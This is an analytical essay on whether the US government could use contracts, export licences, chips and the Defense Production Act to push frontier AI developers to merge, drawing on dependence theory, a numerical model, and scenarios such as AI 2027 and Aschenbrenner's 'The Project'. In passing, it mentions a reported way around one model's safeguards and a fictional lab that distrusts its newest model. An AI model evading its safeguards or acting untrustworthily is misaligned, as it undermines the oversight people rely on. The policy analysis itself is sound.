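# How Exposed Frontier AI Developers Are to Government Pressure to Merge

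## AI developers, what they depend on, and what counts as pressure to merge

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Five American ones stand out in December 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta. They compete with one another and are owned by private investors or public shareholders. Each needs things that a government can grant or withhold, such as military contracts, export licences and permits for data centres. In 2026 officials in Washington restricted access to one company's model and publicly discussed buying shares in several of the companies. Whether a government could go further and make developers merge or pool their work depends on what a company would lose by refusing and what the government would lose by punishing it.

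### The developers and their owners

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Much of the outside money comes from other technology companies. Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). A newer round values the company at $1.25 trillion. Its first $11 billion arrived in early November from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price, and backers from the United Arab Emirates have also joined, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

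Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the listing and a private share sale alongside it raised $107.3 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and Amazon, hold large stakes in it. Fortune (2026) cites court documents showing that Google owns about 14%, with a contractual cap of 15%. Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering*, a weaker source, puts Amazon's stake at close to 15% and adds that the chip and cloud companies in the private sale received non-voting shares.

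The other developers are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, is also Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The merger also gave xAI's foreign backers a claim on SpaceX. A $3 billion investment by Humain, a Saudi AI firm, was due to become SpaceX shares, Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported. Meta, led by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, builds its models in-house and also runs Facebook and Instagram.

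These holdings overlap a good deal. Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns a large piece of Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that the big technology companies stop short of control only because control would raise red flags. That is his guess at their motive, though the ceiling on Google's stake is consistent with it. If a government wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to merge, some of the same shareholders would be on both sides, and they might support the merger or prefer to keep separate stakes in two companies.

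### What counts as consolidation

Consolidation means any step that puts the work of separate developers under fewer owners or under common direction. The most complete form is a full merger, after which one company remains. The xAI and SpaceX deal was a full merger in the corporate sense, but it joined an AI developer to a rocket company with the same founder, so the number of frontier developers did not change.

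A developer can also sell its assets or transfer its staff. It might move its models, data centres and research team to a rival and remain only as a shell company, which for most purposes would have the same effect as a merger. In a joint venture, two developers set up a third company for one purpose, such as training a single very large model, and continue to compete in everything else. The loosest arrangement is pooled computing power, in which developers share their chips and a joint body decides who trains what.

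Renting chips from another developer is different from pooling chips with it. Anthropic has announced an agreement to use chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, data centres of its rival SpaceX. Anthropic decides what to run on them, so the agreement makes it dependent on SpaceX without consolidating the two companies. The arrangement would become pooling if SpaceX gained a say in what Anthropic trained.

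Regulation, government shareholding and state ownership are separate from pressure to merge, although the distinctions are not always clear. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next, Axios reported. Rules like these would bind every developer and leave each one independent. Critics of the wider campaign to slow AI development see something closer to a merger of interests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that coordinated slowing would entrench a cartel of established companies, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. The critics have a point, since companies in a cartel stop deciding for themselves how fast to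 go. But those companies keep their own models, staff and shareholders, and can go back to racing once the agreement lapses, which merged companies mostly can't do.

President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take direct equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Holding 5% of each of five developers would not merge them, but the government would share in their combined profits, and so may look more favorably on a merger than a regulator would.

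State ownership is the hardest to separate from consolidation. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for it. Nationalising one developer would change its owner but not the number of developers, whereas nationalising several would consolidate them under one owner. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judges that the United States is "not close to formal nationalization" but describes a soft version already under way, in which the companies stay private while officials gain more control over who may use a model and when.

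### Orders, conditions, threats and encouragement

A dependency is something a developer needs and another party can withhold. Merger leverage is the ability to make a company accept a merger by threatening or rewarding it through a dependency, without the legal power to order it. Suppose a government wants two AI developers, Alder and Birch, to merge.

If the legislature passes a law that tells Alder and Birch to combine by June, that is an order. Refusing would be illegal, so the government needs no leverage. If the defence ministry offers a ten-year contract that neither company has today, on terms that only a combined company can meet, that is a conditional benefit. Alder and Birch can decline it and be no worse off. If an official tells Alder's board that a licence Alder already holds, for chips in a data centre abroad, will lapse unless Alder sells itself to Birch, that is a threat.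 If a minister says in a speech that the country needs one national AI champion, but offers and threatens nothing, that is encouragement.

Conditions and threats are hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on what the company could have expected anyway. This matters more for AI developers than for most firms. A company that has to keep building data centres constantly needs new permits and licences, so an official can describe almost any refusal as a favour not granted. For a threat to work, the company must also believe that the government will carry it out, which is doubtful if doing so would deprive the government of a model that its own analysts use every day.

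Pressure from the top of government can change a company board's decision without any order. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, the board said on 17 November 2026 that it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reversed itself, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia needs export licences from the same administration, as its directors would have known. But who should run a company is a smaller question than whether it should exist, and the board may have had its own reasons to want Huang back.

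The closest real case of a government promoting a merger of AI companies is the Canadian developer Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, Germany, agreed in April 2026. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, encouraged it in a statement calling it "a big moment for Canadian A.I.", quoted in Observer's *Aidan Gomez's Cohere Acquires Germany's Aleph Alpha in Sovereign A.I. Push* (2026). The German government offered more concrete support. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, it planned to act as an anchor customer and to favour "sovereign AI" in public purchasing, meaning systems whose customers keep control of their data and infrastructure. Both companies wanted the deal, though, and Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build large language models. The deal still awaited final regulatory approval in September, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise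 should have to choose*.

### What developers need, and what protects them

Defence and intelligence contracts bring developers revenue and a reputation for reliability that helps them win other customers. Governments in turn come to rely on their suppliers. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

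Much of that work requires clearances. A company needs a facility clearance, which is the US government's approval to hold classified information, and its employees need their own clearances. Without these, it loses access to classified projects, however good its models are.

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, and they cover advanced chips. A US developer may therefore need permission from Washington to fill an overseas data centre with the best chips. The Commerce Department keeps adjusting these rules. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the department moved against Chinese AI developers' renting of restricted chips through overseas data centres.

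Developers depend on many authorities for energy and permits, because a large data centre needs a grid connection, a site and often its own generators. States and towns decide some of these matters, so a president does not fully control them. During OpenAI's autumn fundraising, investors worried that the midterm elections would bring new obstacles to construction, Hindustan Times reported.

A government can put pressure on developers indirectly, through their cloud providers. Developers rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon is Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Public reporting summarised in The Cairo Review suggests that Amazon's cloud arm alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that the government then had access to the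 model temporarily restricted.

Developers have private capital, political influence and mobile staff to help them resist this pressure. Capital can replace lost government income, though not always when a company needs it. OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion this autumn but cut its target to at most $20 billion when AI stocks fell. Political influence makes it riskier for officials to carry out a threat. If staff leave, a buyer loses much of what it would be paying for. Employees' reactions would depend on the merger's purpose. Axios has reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those employees would probably resist a merger meant to speed up development but might welcome one meant to slow it down.

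### Why a government might want fewer developers, or might not

One reason a government might want AI developers to merge is to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training that in effect are the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and fewer developers would mean fewer places to guard. Computing power is also scarce, and rival developers use it on separate training runs that partly repeat one another, while a single developer could attempt a larger run. Rivalry with China adds urgency. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

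The safety argument seems to me the strongest of these.

According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He called such a delay "very substantial" because US developers "are rarely more than a few months apart". A merged developer with no close domestic rival could wait without falling behind another US company. Because the competition is so close, Amodei instead wants a law that holds every company to the same pace.

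Each of these reasons has a counterargument. A single developer's weights would be a single target, so one successful theft or disloyal employee could give away the country's best work. If the merged company bet on the wrong technical approach, no rival would be there to show it. Customers would lose the choice that keeps prices down. A merger could also weaken the government leverage that brought it about, because the government can replace one of five suppliers if it refuses a job, but has to negotiate with a sole supplier.

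Fear of concentrated power, whoever holds it, also weighs against pressure to merge. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes the idea that powerful technology needs central management or government ownership. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, attacked even Amodei's proposed rules as "regulatory capture", arguing that giants can afford them and start-ups can't. An administration that listens to him has a reason not to push developers to merge. Even in China, where the state has far more power over private firms, The Cairo Review expects the state to steer developers rather than seize them, partly because a takeover could drive off the researchers who make a developer valuable.

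### Whether any government has proposed a merger

No government is known to have ordered leading AI developers to merge, or to have publicly proposed it, based on news coverage up to early December 2026. Most of that coverage is American, and it could have missed a private suggestion or a proposal in another country. Governments have publicly asked for other kinds of things. The accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with Trump in September is voluntary and deals largely with internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has spoken only tentatively about equity stakes, saying "I might" when asked about OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with TIME.

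A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains the wording that leaves the most room for a merger. It refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, not as an imminent policy.

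## Theory and scenarios on when dependence gives a government leverage

A developer that needs an export licence depends on the government that issues it, but that dependence alone doesn't let the government force a merger. The developer's owners would weigh what they might lose by refusing against what they would lose by merging. Sociologists, management scholars and political scientists have studied similar choices since the 1960s, mostly with ordinary firms, mines and banks in mind. Their work explains fairly well why some dependencies give a government a great deal of leverage and others almost none.

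### Theories of power and dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He defined this power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B depends on A more when B badly wants something that A controls, and less when B can get it elsewhere. Two parties can also depend on each other. A defence ministry has power over a developer that wants its contracts, and the developer has power over the ministry if the ministry's analysts can't do without the developer's models.

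Emerson also wrote that the weaker side can improve its position by learning to care less about what the stronger side controls, finding another source, joining with others in the same position, or giving the stronger side something it comes to value. An AI developer might replace government revenue with commercial sales or generate its own electricity. A government that threatens several developers at once gives them a reason to resist it together.

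Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organisation depends most on a resource that is important to it, that few others can supply, and that the holder can grant or withhold at will. Importance covers both how much of the business involves the resource and whether the business could continue without it. For instance, a facility clearance brings in no revenue by itself, but a developer can't do classified work without one.

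They also listed conditions that make an organisation more likely to give in to an outside demand. One is that the outsider can see whether the organisation has complied, which is easy with a merger. Another is that the demand does not conflict with what other powerful parties want. A merger is less likely to meet this condition, because a developer answers to investors, cloud partners and employees as well as to officials.

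Pfeffer and Salancik saw mergers largely as a way for companies to escape dependence, by buying a supplier or absorbing a competitor. A government that used its leverage to make AI developers merge would therefore create a company over which it had less leverage.

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon drew on the history of oil and mining to describe what he called the obsolescing bargain. Before an oil company invests, it can go to another country, so the host government offers good terms. Once the company has spent its money on wells it can't move, the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the business.

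Like an oil field, a large data centre can't be moved, and neither can its grid connection. Vernon's theory therefore predicts that a developer will have the most influence over a host government, whether in Washington or abroad, before it builds, and that the host may ask for more afterwards. But the host's leverage is limited because chips become outdated within a few years and a company can copy its model weights to another site. A developer is also usually planning its next data centre while it finishes the last one, and a government that wants the next one has a reason to honour the old deal. Vernon's theory therefore implies that a developer is most exposed when it stops growing.

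Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that many international networks, such as the messaging system banks use for payments, run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs agencies and laws that let it use the hub this way.

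For AI developers, the obvious hubs are Nvidia and the hyperscalers. A government could pressure a developer through one of these companies without dealing with the developer at all. Amazon's cloud arm reportedly warned officials about Anthropic's Fable 5, which looks like a small case of the panopticon effect. The Cairo Review concludes more broadly that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of the most advanced models. However, Farrell and Newman's main cases concern states acting against foreign rivals. Nvidia and Amazon are large American companies that own shares in American developers and sell to them, so they would have their own reasons to resist.

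### A model of the owners' decision

These ideas fit into a simple model. Suppose a government tells Alder, one of the two invented developers in the earlier example, that it will lose something unless it merges with Birch. Let *p* be the chance that the government carries out the threat if Alder refuses, *L* what Alder's owners would then lose, *M* what the merger would cost them, and *S* what the government offers in return. The owners accept if

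*p* × *L* > *M* − *S*

*M* includes everything the owners would lose: money from selling their shares at a poor price, control over the company, and the value lost if staff quit. The model treats the owners as one person who cares only about expected money.

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Alder is worth $1,000 billion, the merger would cost its owners $150 billion, and the government offers nothing in return. If refusing would lose Alder $10 billion in government contracts, its owners refuse even when they are certain the government will carry out its threat, because the merger would cost them more. If refusing would lose Alder its chips or its export permission, at a cost of $400 billion, they accept once *p*, the probability they assign to the government carrying out its threat, exceeds 150 ÷ 400, or 0.375.

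| Threat (invented figures, $ billion) | *L* | *M* − *S* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of government contracts | 10 | 150 | None: owners refuse even a certain threat |
| Loss of contracts, after which commercial customers also leave | 210 | 150 | 0.71 |
| Loss of chips or export permission, half of it replaceable | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Loss of chips or export permission, with no replacement | 400 | 150 | 0.375 |
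| The same, with an offer of 50 from the government | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |

A threat to Alder's government contracts becomes serious only if it spreads to customers with no ties to the government. A threat to its chip supply is half as strong if Alder can replace half the chips.

The value of *p* depends partly on the government's own needs. A government will carry out a threat only if doing so is worth more to it than it costs. Suppose Alder's owners think the government would gain $100 billion by following through, mostly because other companies would then take its threats seriously. They think any cost to the government from zero to $200 billion is equally likely. Then *p* is 0.5, and they accept the merger to save their chips. Now suppose intelligence agencies begin to use Alder's model every day, and the owners come to think any cost from zero to $400 billion is equally likely. *p* falls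 to 0.25 and the owners refuse, though they need the chips as much as before.

This suggests that the threats that would hurt a developer most are often the least credible. A ministry can drop one supplier's contract and turn to the other four. Cutting a leading developer off from chips would weaken the country's position against China and probably hurt the stock market. Officials can try something in between, such as delaying a licence for a few months. But if the owners think a delay is 80% likely and expect it to cost them $50 billion, their expected loss is $40 billion, still far short of $150 billion.

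The owners must also believe that a merger would end the threat. Suppose they put the chance of losing their chips at 0.45 if they refuse and 0.10 if they agree, because the same officials might come back with another demand. The merger lowers their expected loss by only 0.35 × 400, or $140 billion, so they refuse. If a firm promise of no further demands removed the remaining risk, the merger would lower their expected loss by $180 billion, and they would accept. Vernon's oil companies had good reason to doubt such promises, and a president can't bind the next one.

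Government money matters more when a company is weak. Suppose Alder's value falls from $1,000 billion to $300 billion and everything else shrinks in proportion, so that *M* is $45 billion and *L* is $120 billion. The break-even chance is still 0.375. But if the government offers $40 billion, which would have mattered much less at the higher value, the net cost of the merger drops to $5 billion and the break-even chance to about 0.04, making the merger closer to a rescue than a threat.

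Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to act in roughly that situation, but through public ownership, not a merger. The two companies are far from it now, since both found investors this autumn.

The model's weakest assumption is that owners act as one person. A founder who enjoys running a company may put *M* much higher than a pension fund would, and shareholders who own parts of both companies may put it lower. Birch's owners also have to agree. If the government has an even chance of persuading each side independently, it has a one in four chance of persuading both.

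### Five tests for a dependency

The theories and the model lead to five questions about anything a developer needs from a government.

| Test | Question | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Would losing it cost the owners about as much as a merger would? | Sets *L* |
| Substitutes | Could the developer get it elsewhere, and how soon? | Lowers *L* |
| Official discretion | Can officials withhold it without a new law, and without a court quickly reversing them? | Limits *p* |
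| Credibility | What would the government itself lose by withholding it? | Limits *p* |
| Tie to a merger | Can officials make it depend on a merger, and promise to stop there? | Decides whether accepting makes the owners safer |

Discretion and credibility both affect *p*, but they are different. An official who must issue a permit to anyone who meets published standards lacks the discretion to threaten a qualified applicant. An official who may refuse a contract for almost any reason has the discretion, but may need the supplier too much for a threat to be credible.

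The last test is easy to overlook. Export rules, for instance, govern who may receive chips and where. An official could invent a link between those rules and who owns an AI developer, but a court or a rival agency might well challenge it. A purchasing contract is easier to tie to a merger, because the buyer can ask for a capacity that no single developer has.

### The prediction of a single national project

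In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction that American developers will merge. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, to decide the military balance between countries, and he thinks it absurd that the US government would leave it to start-ups. He thinks a frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading lab, would make officials take superintelligence seriously. He expects a government project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

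Aschenbrenner doubts the government would need to seize anything. He suggests it could use defence contracts to set up a joint venture with the developers and the large cloud companies, and compares this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The developers would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. He cites the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as a precedent.

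I don't find the precedent persuasive. The 2023 commitments required little of the companies, so *M* was close to zero and a polite request was enough. Asking them to give up their independence would be a much bigger request. His comparison with the atomic bomb programme has a similar weakness, because no company was selling atomic bombs in 1941 and the government had no shareholders to win over. He does point out that the programme began slowly, with only $6,000 for the physicist Enrico Fermi's research, and became a full-scale effort only in December 1941. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes slowness in Washington as proof that nothing will happen.

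His argument about security is better. He thinks that a private company probably can't withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, and that only a government can provide some of the protection needed, including guards for the data centres. Developers would then depend on the government for protection that has few substitutes. But this would give the government little leverage to force a merger, because a government that fears the theft of model weights can hardly make a credible threat to leave them unguarded, and it could protect five companies separately if it chose to.

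Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course. Most of the political ones were not: the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and export controls had loosened. The period Aschenbrenner named has only just begun, so this is stronger evidence against his view of how officials think than against his dates.

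A government-led programme also does not have to involve a merger. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant*, the commission wanted long-term contracts for multiple leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, together with the DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority designation.

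The DX rating could still put indirect pressure on developers because it moves a contract ahead of all of a supplier's other orders. If only one developer received the rating, the others would wait longer for chips, so officials could hurt them without making a threat.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that consolidating computing power under one organisation would alone bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. With heavy government spending as well, a run of 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, which earlier work had placed at the end of the decade, might have been possible by the end of 2027. The annual cost would have been smaller, as a share of the economy, than NASA's budget during the Apollo programme. A project that began now would presumably miss that date. A gain of one year is large if developers are only months apart, but pooling computing power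 would provide much of it without a full merger.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked in 2024 whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They leaned against it, mostly because it would concentrate power. This matters for leverage because officials who share this worry would be less willing to fight for a merger.

### Consolidation in AI 2027

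AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, contains the most detailed story of a forced consolidation. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model with strong hacking abilities. The president's advisers talk him out of nationalising the company, since that would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for tighter security terms in its defence contract. The new terms come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model, and the White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

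By August, officials have a contingency plan in case America's lead shrinks. They could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president special powers over defence production, to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

The story then splits in two. In the branch where OpenBrain slows down because it no longer trusts its newest model, the president negotiates with the other developers in November 2027. Their leaders agree to "support, rather than resist, a form of soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The president then uses the DPA to effectively shut down the five leading rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Executives from the absorbed companies join government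 officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain.

This is consolidation by my earlier definition, although the rivals mostly sell their chips and OpenBrain survives as the one developer. The president thinks he has the legal power to take the chips, but he bargains first and offers a say in decisions in return, so *S* is large. The rivals are also well behind and have already lost their customers to OpenBrain, so *M* is small. A large *S* and a small *M* would both make a merger easier to get than in my worked example, even with a weak threat.

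Whether the DPA would allow this is a legal question. The scenario's account of leverage depends on one company being far ahead, so that everyone can see who should get the chips. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) questions that assumption, given the state of the race at the start of 2026. If several developers are close to one another, each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the government will choose it, and the government has no easy way to choose among them.

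A scenario can show whether a chain of events makes sense and bring out an assumption like this one that a general argument would hide. It can't show how likely the events are. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even if the story becomes easier to believe. The scenario's writers seem aware of this, writing that they are "not particularly attached to this particular scenario" and don't recommend many of the choices in it.

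### Gradual control

Many observers think that governments will get what they want from developers without merging them. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will escalate in stages. Officials would first ask for reports, test results and notice of large computing clusters, then attach conditions to training runs and releases. Next they would draw developers into classified work, direct some of the developers' capacity, and control priority access to hardware and power. They would seriously consider full nationalisation only if these measures fell short or in a crisis.

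In the model, this path is easier because the owners lose less by agreeing. Suppose officials want a seat on Alder's board, and Alder's owners think this would cost them $5 billion. The same $10 billion contract threat that could never bring about a merger now works if the owners think it is more than 50% likely to be carried out. Governments can make many other demands of this size, such as permanent inspectors like those the US nuclear regulator keeps at power plants, licences for large training runs, or a say over who the customers are. Each leaves the owners with most of what they had. A government that can easily get these things gains less from a merger, because it should count only what the merger would add.

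The Cairo Review lists four events that could move Washington further along: a model that clearly crosses a danger threshold, for example in cyberattacks or biology; a training run that officials learn about too late; military dependence on the models; and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Not all of these are reasons to merge. Learning about a training run too late is an argument for inspectors. Military dependence makes officials want more control, but it also makes their threats less believable, as the worked example showed. Of the four, a Chinese breakthrough is the strongest reason to merge, because it would immediately make pooled computing power more valuable.

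Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks it unlikely that most democracies will seize AI companies, but argues that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and similar measures. He mentions reports that the Indian government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. If the reports are correct, a government can tie computing power to ownership, which is part of the fifth test. But a company can grant a small stake much more easily than it can agree to a merger, and Kalash suggests that a public stake could help companies by making them look more legitimate.

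In *Locked Down*, Leicht is more certain that the state will take control. He expects states to absorb AI as they have absorbed other powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers. He observes that American interventions often get "half-reverted", but that some measures usually remain. The reversals should make developers doubt the next threat, but the remaining measures may add up. A government that ended up with directors on the boards of both Alder and Birch could propose a merger through them.

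### What pressure might do to the company

So far the model has assumed that the merged company would be worth having. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, jhallard doubts that it would be. The writer, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer for a few years, assumes that a determined government can change any law that stands in its way, and considers what the government would be left with.

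In jhallard's thought experiment, the government first obtains an existing model, which falls behind its competitors within a few months. It then forces the developer to retrain a newer model to remove refusals that officials dislike. The staff comply, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within about a month, and their teams need reorganising. Investors notice that the government can requisition what they have paid for, and the company, which has promised billions of dollars for computing power, can't raise enough money. The government steps in with loans and asks for board seats and security clearances in return. By then the best customers and staff have gone to competitors, and officials control a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

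The essay argues that much of what makes a developer good is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't easily write down. A government can't confiscate the knowledge of which experiment to trust or who works well with whom. jhallard gives the example of Meta, which hired leading researchers from its rivals with enormous pay packages and, as of early 2026, had not caught up. In the model's terms, coercion makes a merger worse for the owners and less valuable to the government.

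The argument is plausible but weaker when applied to mergers. In jhallard's story, staff and customers have somewhere else to go. If the government pressured one developer, they could move to four others. If it merged all five, they would have to choose between the merged company, a start-up, a foreign developer or another line of work. Tacit knowledge therefore protects developers less with each successive merger.

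The other weakness is the assumption that people will keep doing the research. In AI 2027, the American developers lose some staff to security rules, but this matters little because AI systems already do most of the work and the government wants the developers' chips. Even in that scenario, the White House drops a plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive after employees protest. But if AI systems take over most research, a government will be able to merge developers by moving computers, and a researcher's threat to resign will carry much less weight than it does today.

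jhallard also points to another option for a government that finds a leading developer uncooperative. It can help a more willing company to catch up, for example by reordering deliveries of chips. That takes months or years for new chips, but perhaps weeks for a data centre that already exists. A government with this option can do without a merger. It can also use the option as a threat, if the uncooperative developer believes that the favoured company would really catch up.

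### Forecasts of nationalisation

In March 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a government project to build AGI might be better, but that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took away office jobs and also refused to work with the military. Elon Musk called this a "good point". None of the three is neutral, and Karp's company sells to the military.

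*What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* (Wong and Shroff, The Atlantic, April) reported that the administration was exploring options from closer oversight to nationalisation. Legal experts stressed that the government would have to compensate the owners of any property it seized. Two developers are each worth more than a trillion dollars, so compensation would be a serious obstacle. It also makes threats more attractive to officials, since the government pays only what it offers if owners accept a merger under pressure.

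These predictions are hard to compare because the writers use the word nationalisation for different things. Kalash, who thinks nationalisation has already begun, includes export controls, while legal experts who talk about compensation mean the seizure of property. A question that could settle the matter would have to specify the companies, the date and the cause. One such question is whether, by the end of 2028, at least two of the five leading American developers will come under common ownership because a government made some benefit or penalty depend on it. Aschenbrenner's essay implies yes, and Kalash's suggests no.

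## What the law lets a government demand and who must agree to a merger

In the AI 2027 scenario, the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to close rival AI projects and sell their computing power to the leading developer. No current American statute explicitly gives a president that power, and none lets officials order two private companies to merge. But several statutes let officials withhold things developers need, and a government could use them to bargain for a merger. How well that would work depends on how far the courts would let officials go and whose agreement the companies would need.

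### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act was still in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Its last long renewal ran out in September 2025. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks and then extended it to January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The next deadline was 30 September 2026 (2026 edition of the same report). The December date comes from a temporary funding law (text in Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026) that took effect in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Four sections of the Act never expire, including those on voluntary agreements between companies and on reviews of foreign investment.

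Title I lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other work. That power covers what a developer produces, not who owns it. Officials could make Alder, the invented developer from the earlier examples, run the Pentagon's jobs first, but Alder would remain independent.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence, which comes closer to forcing a merger. To control a civilian market this way, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get what it needs without serious disruption to civilian buyers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. If he directed next year's supply of advanced chips to a single training project, he would not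 be ordering Alder to merge, but Alder could hardly compete without chips. If he offered chips only to a combined company, government lawyers could point to the words "upon such conditions".

That would be a weak argument, because who owns a buyer has little to do with whether chips are scarce. Critics made a related objection to President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report on their largest models, saying that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought the objection doubtful. But Biden's order appeared to rest on a section that expressly lets the president collect information, and no section expressly lets him shut down research.

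Title II of the original Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to lapse in 1953. The president in AI 2027 would need a similar power or a very broad reading of the allocation power.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents declare national emergencies often, so this limit might not restrain a president determined to act.

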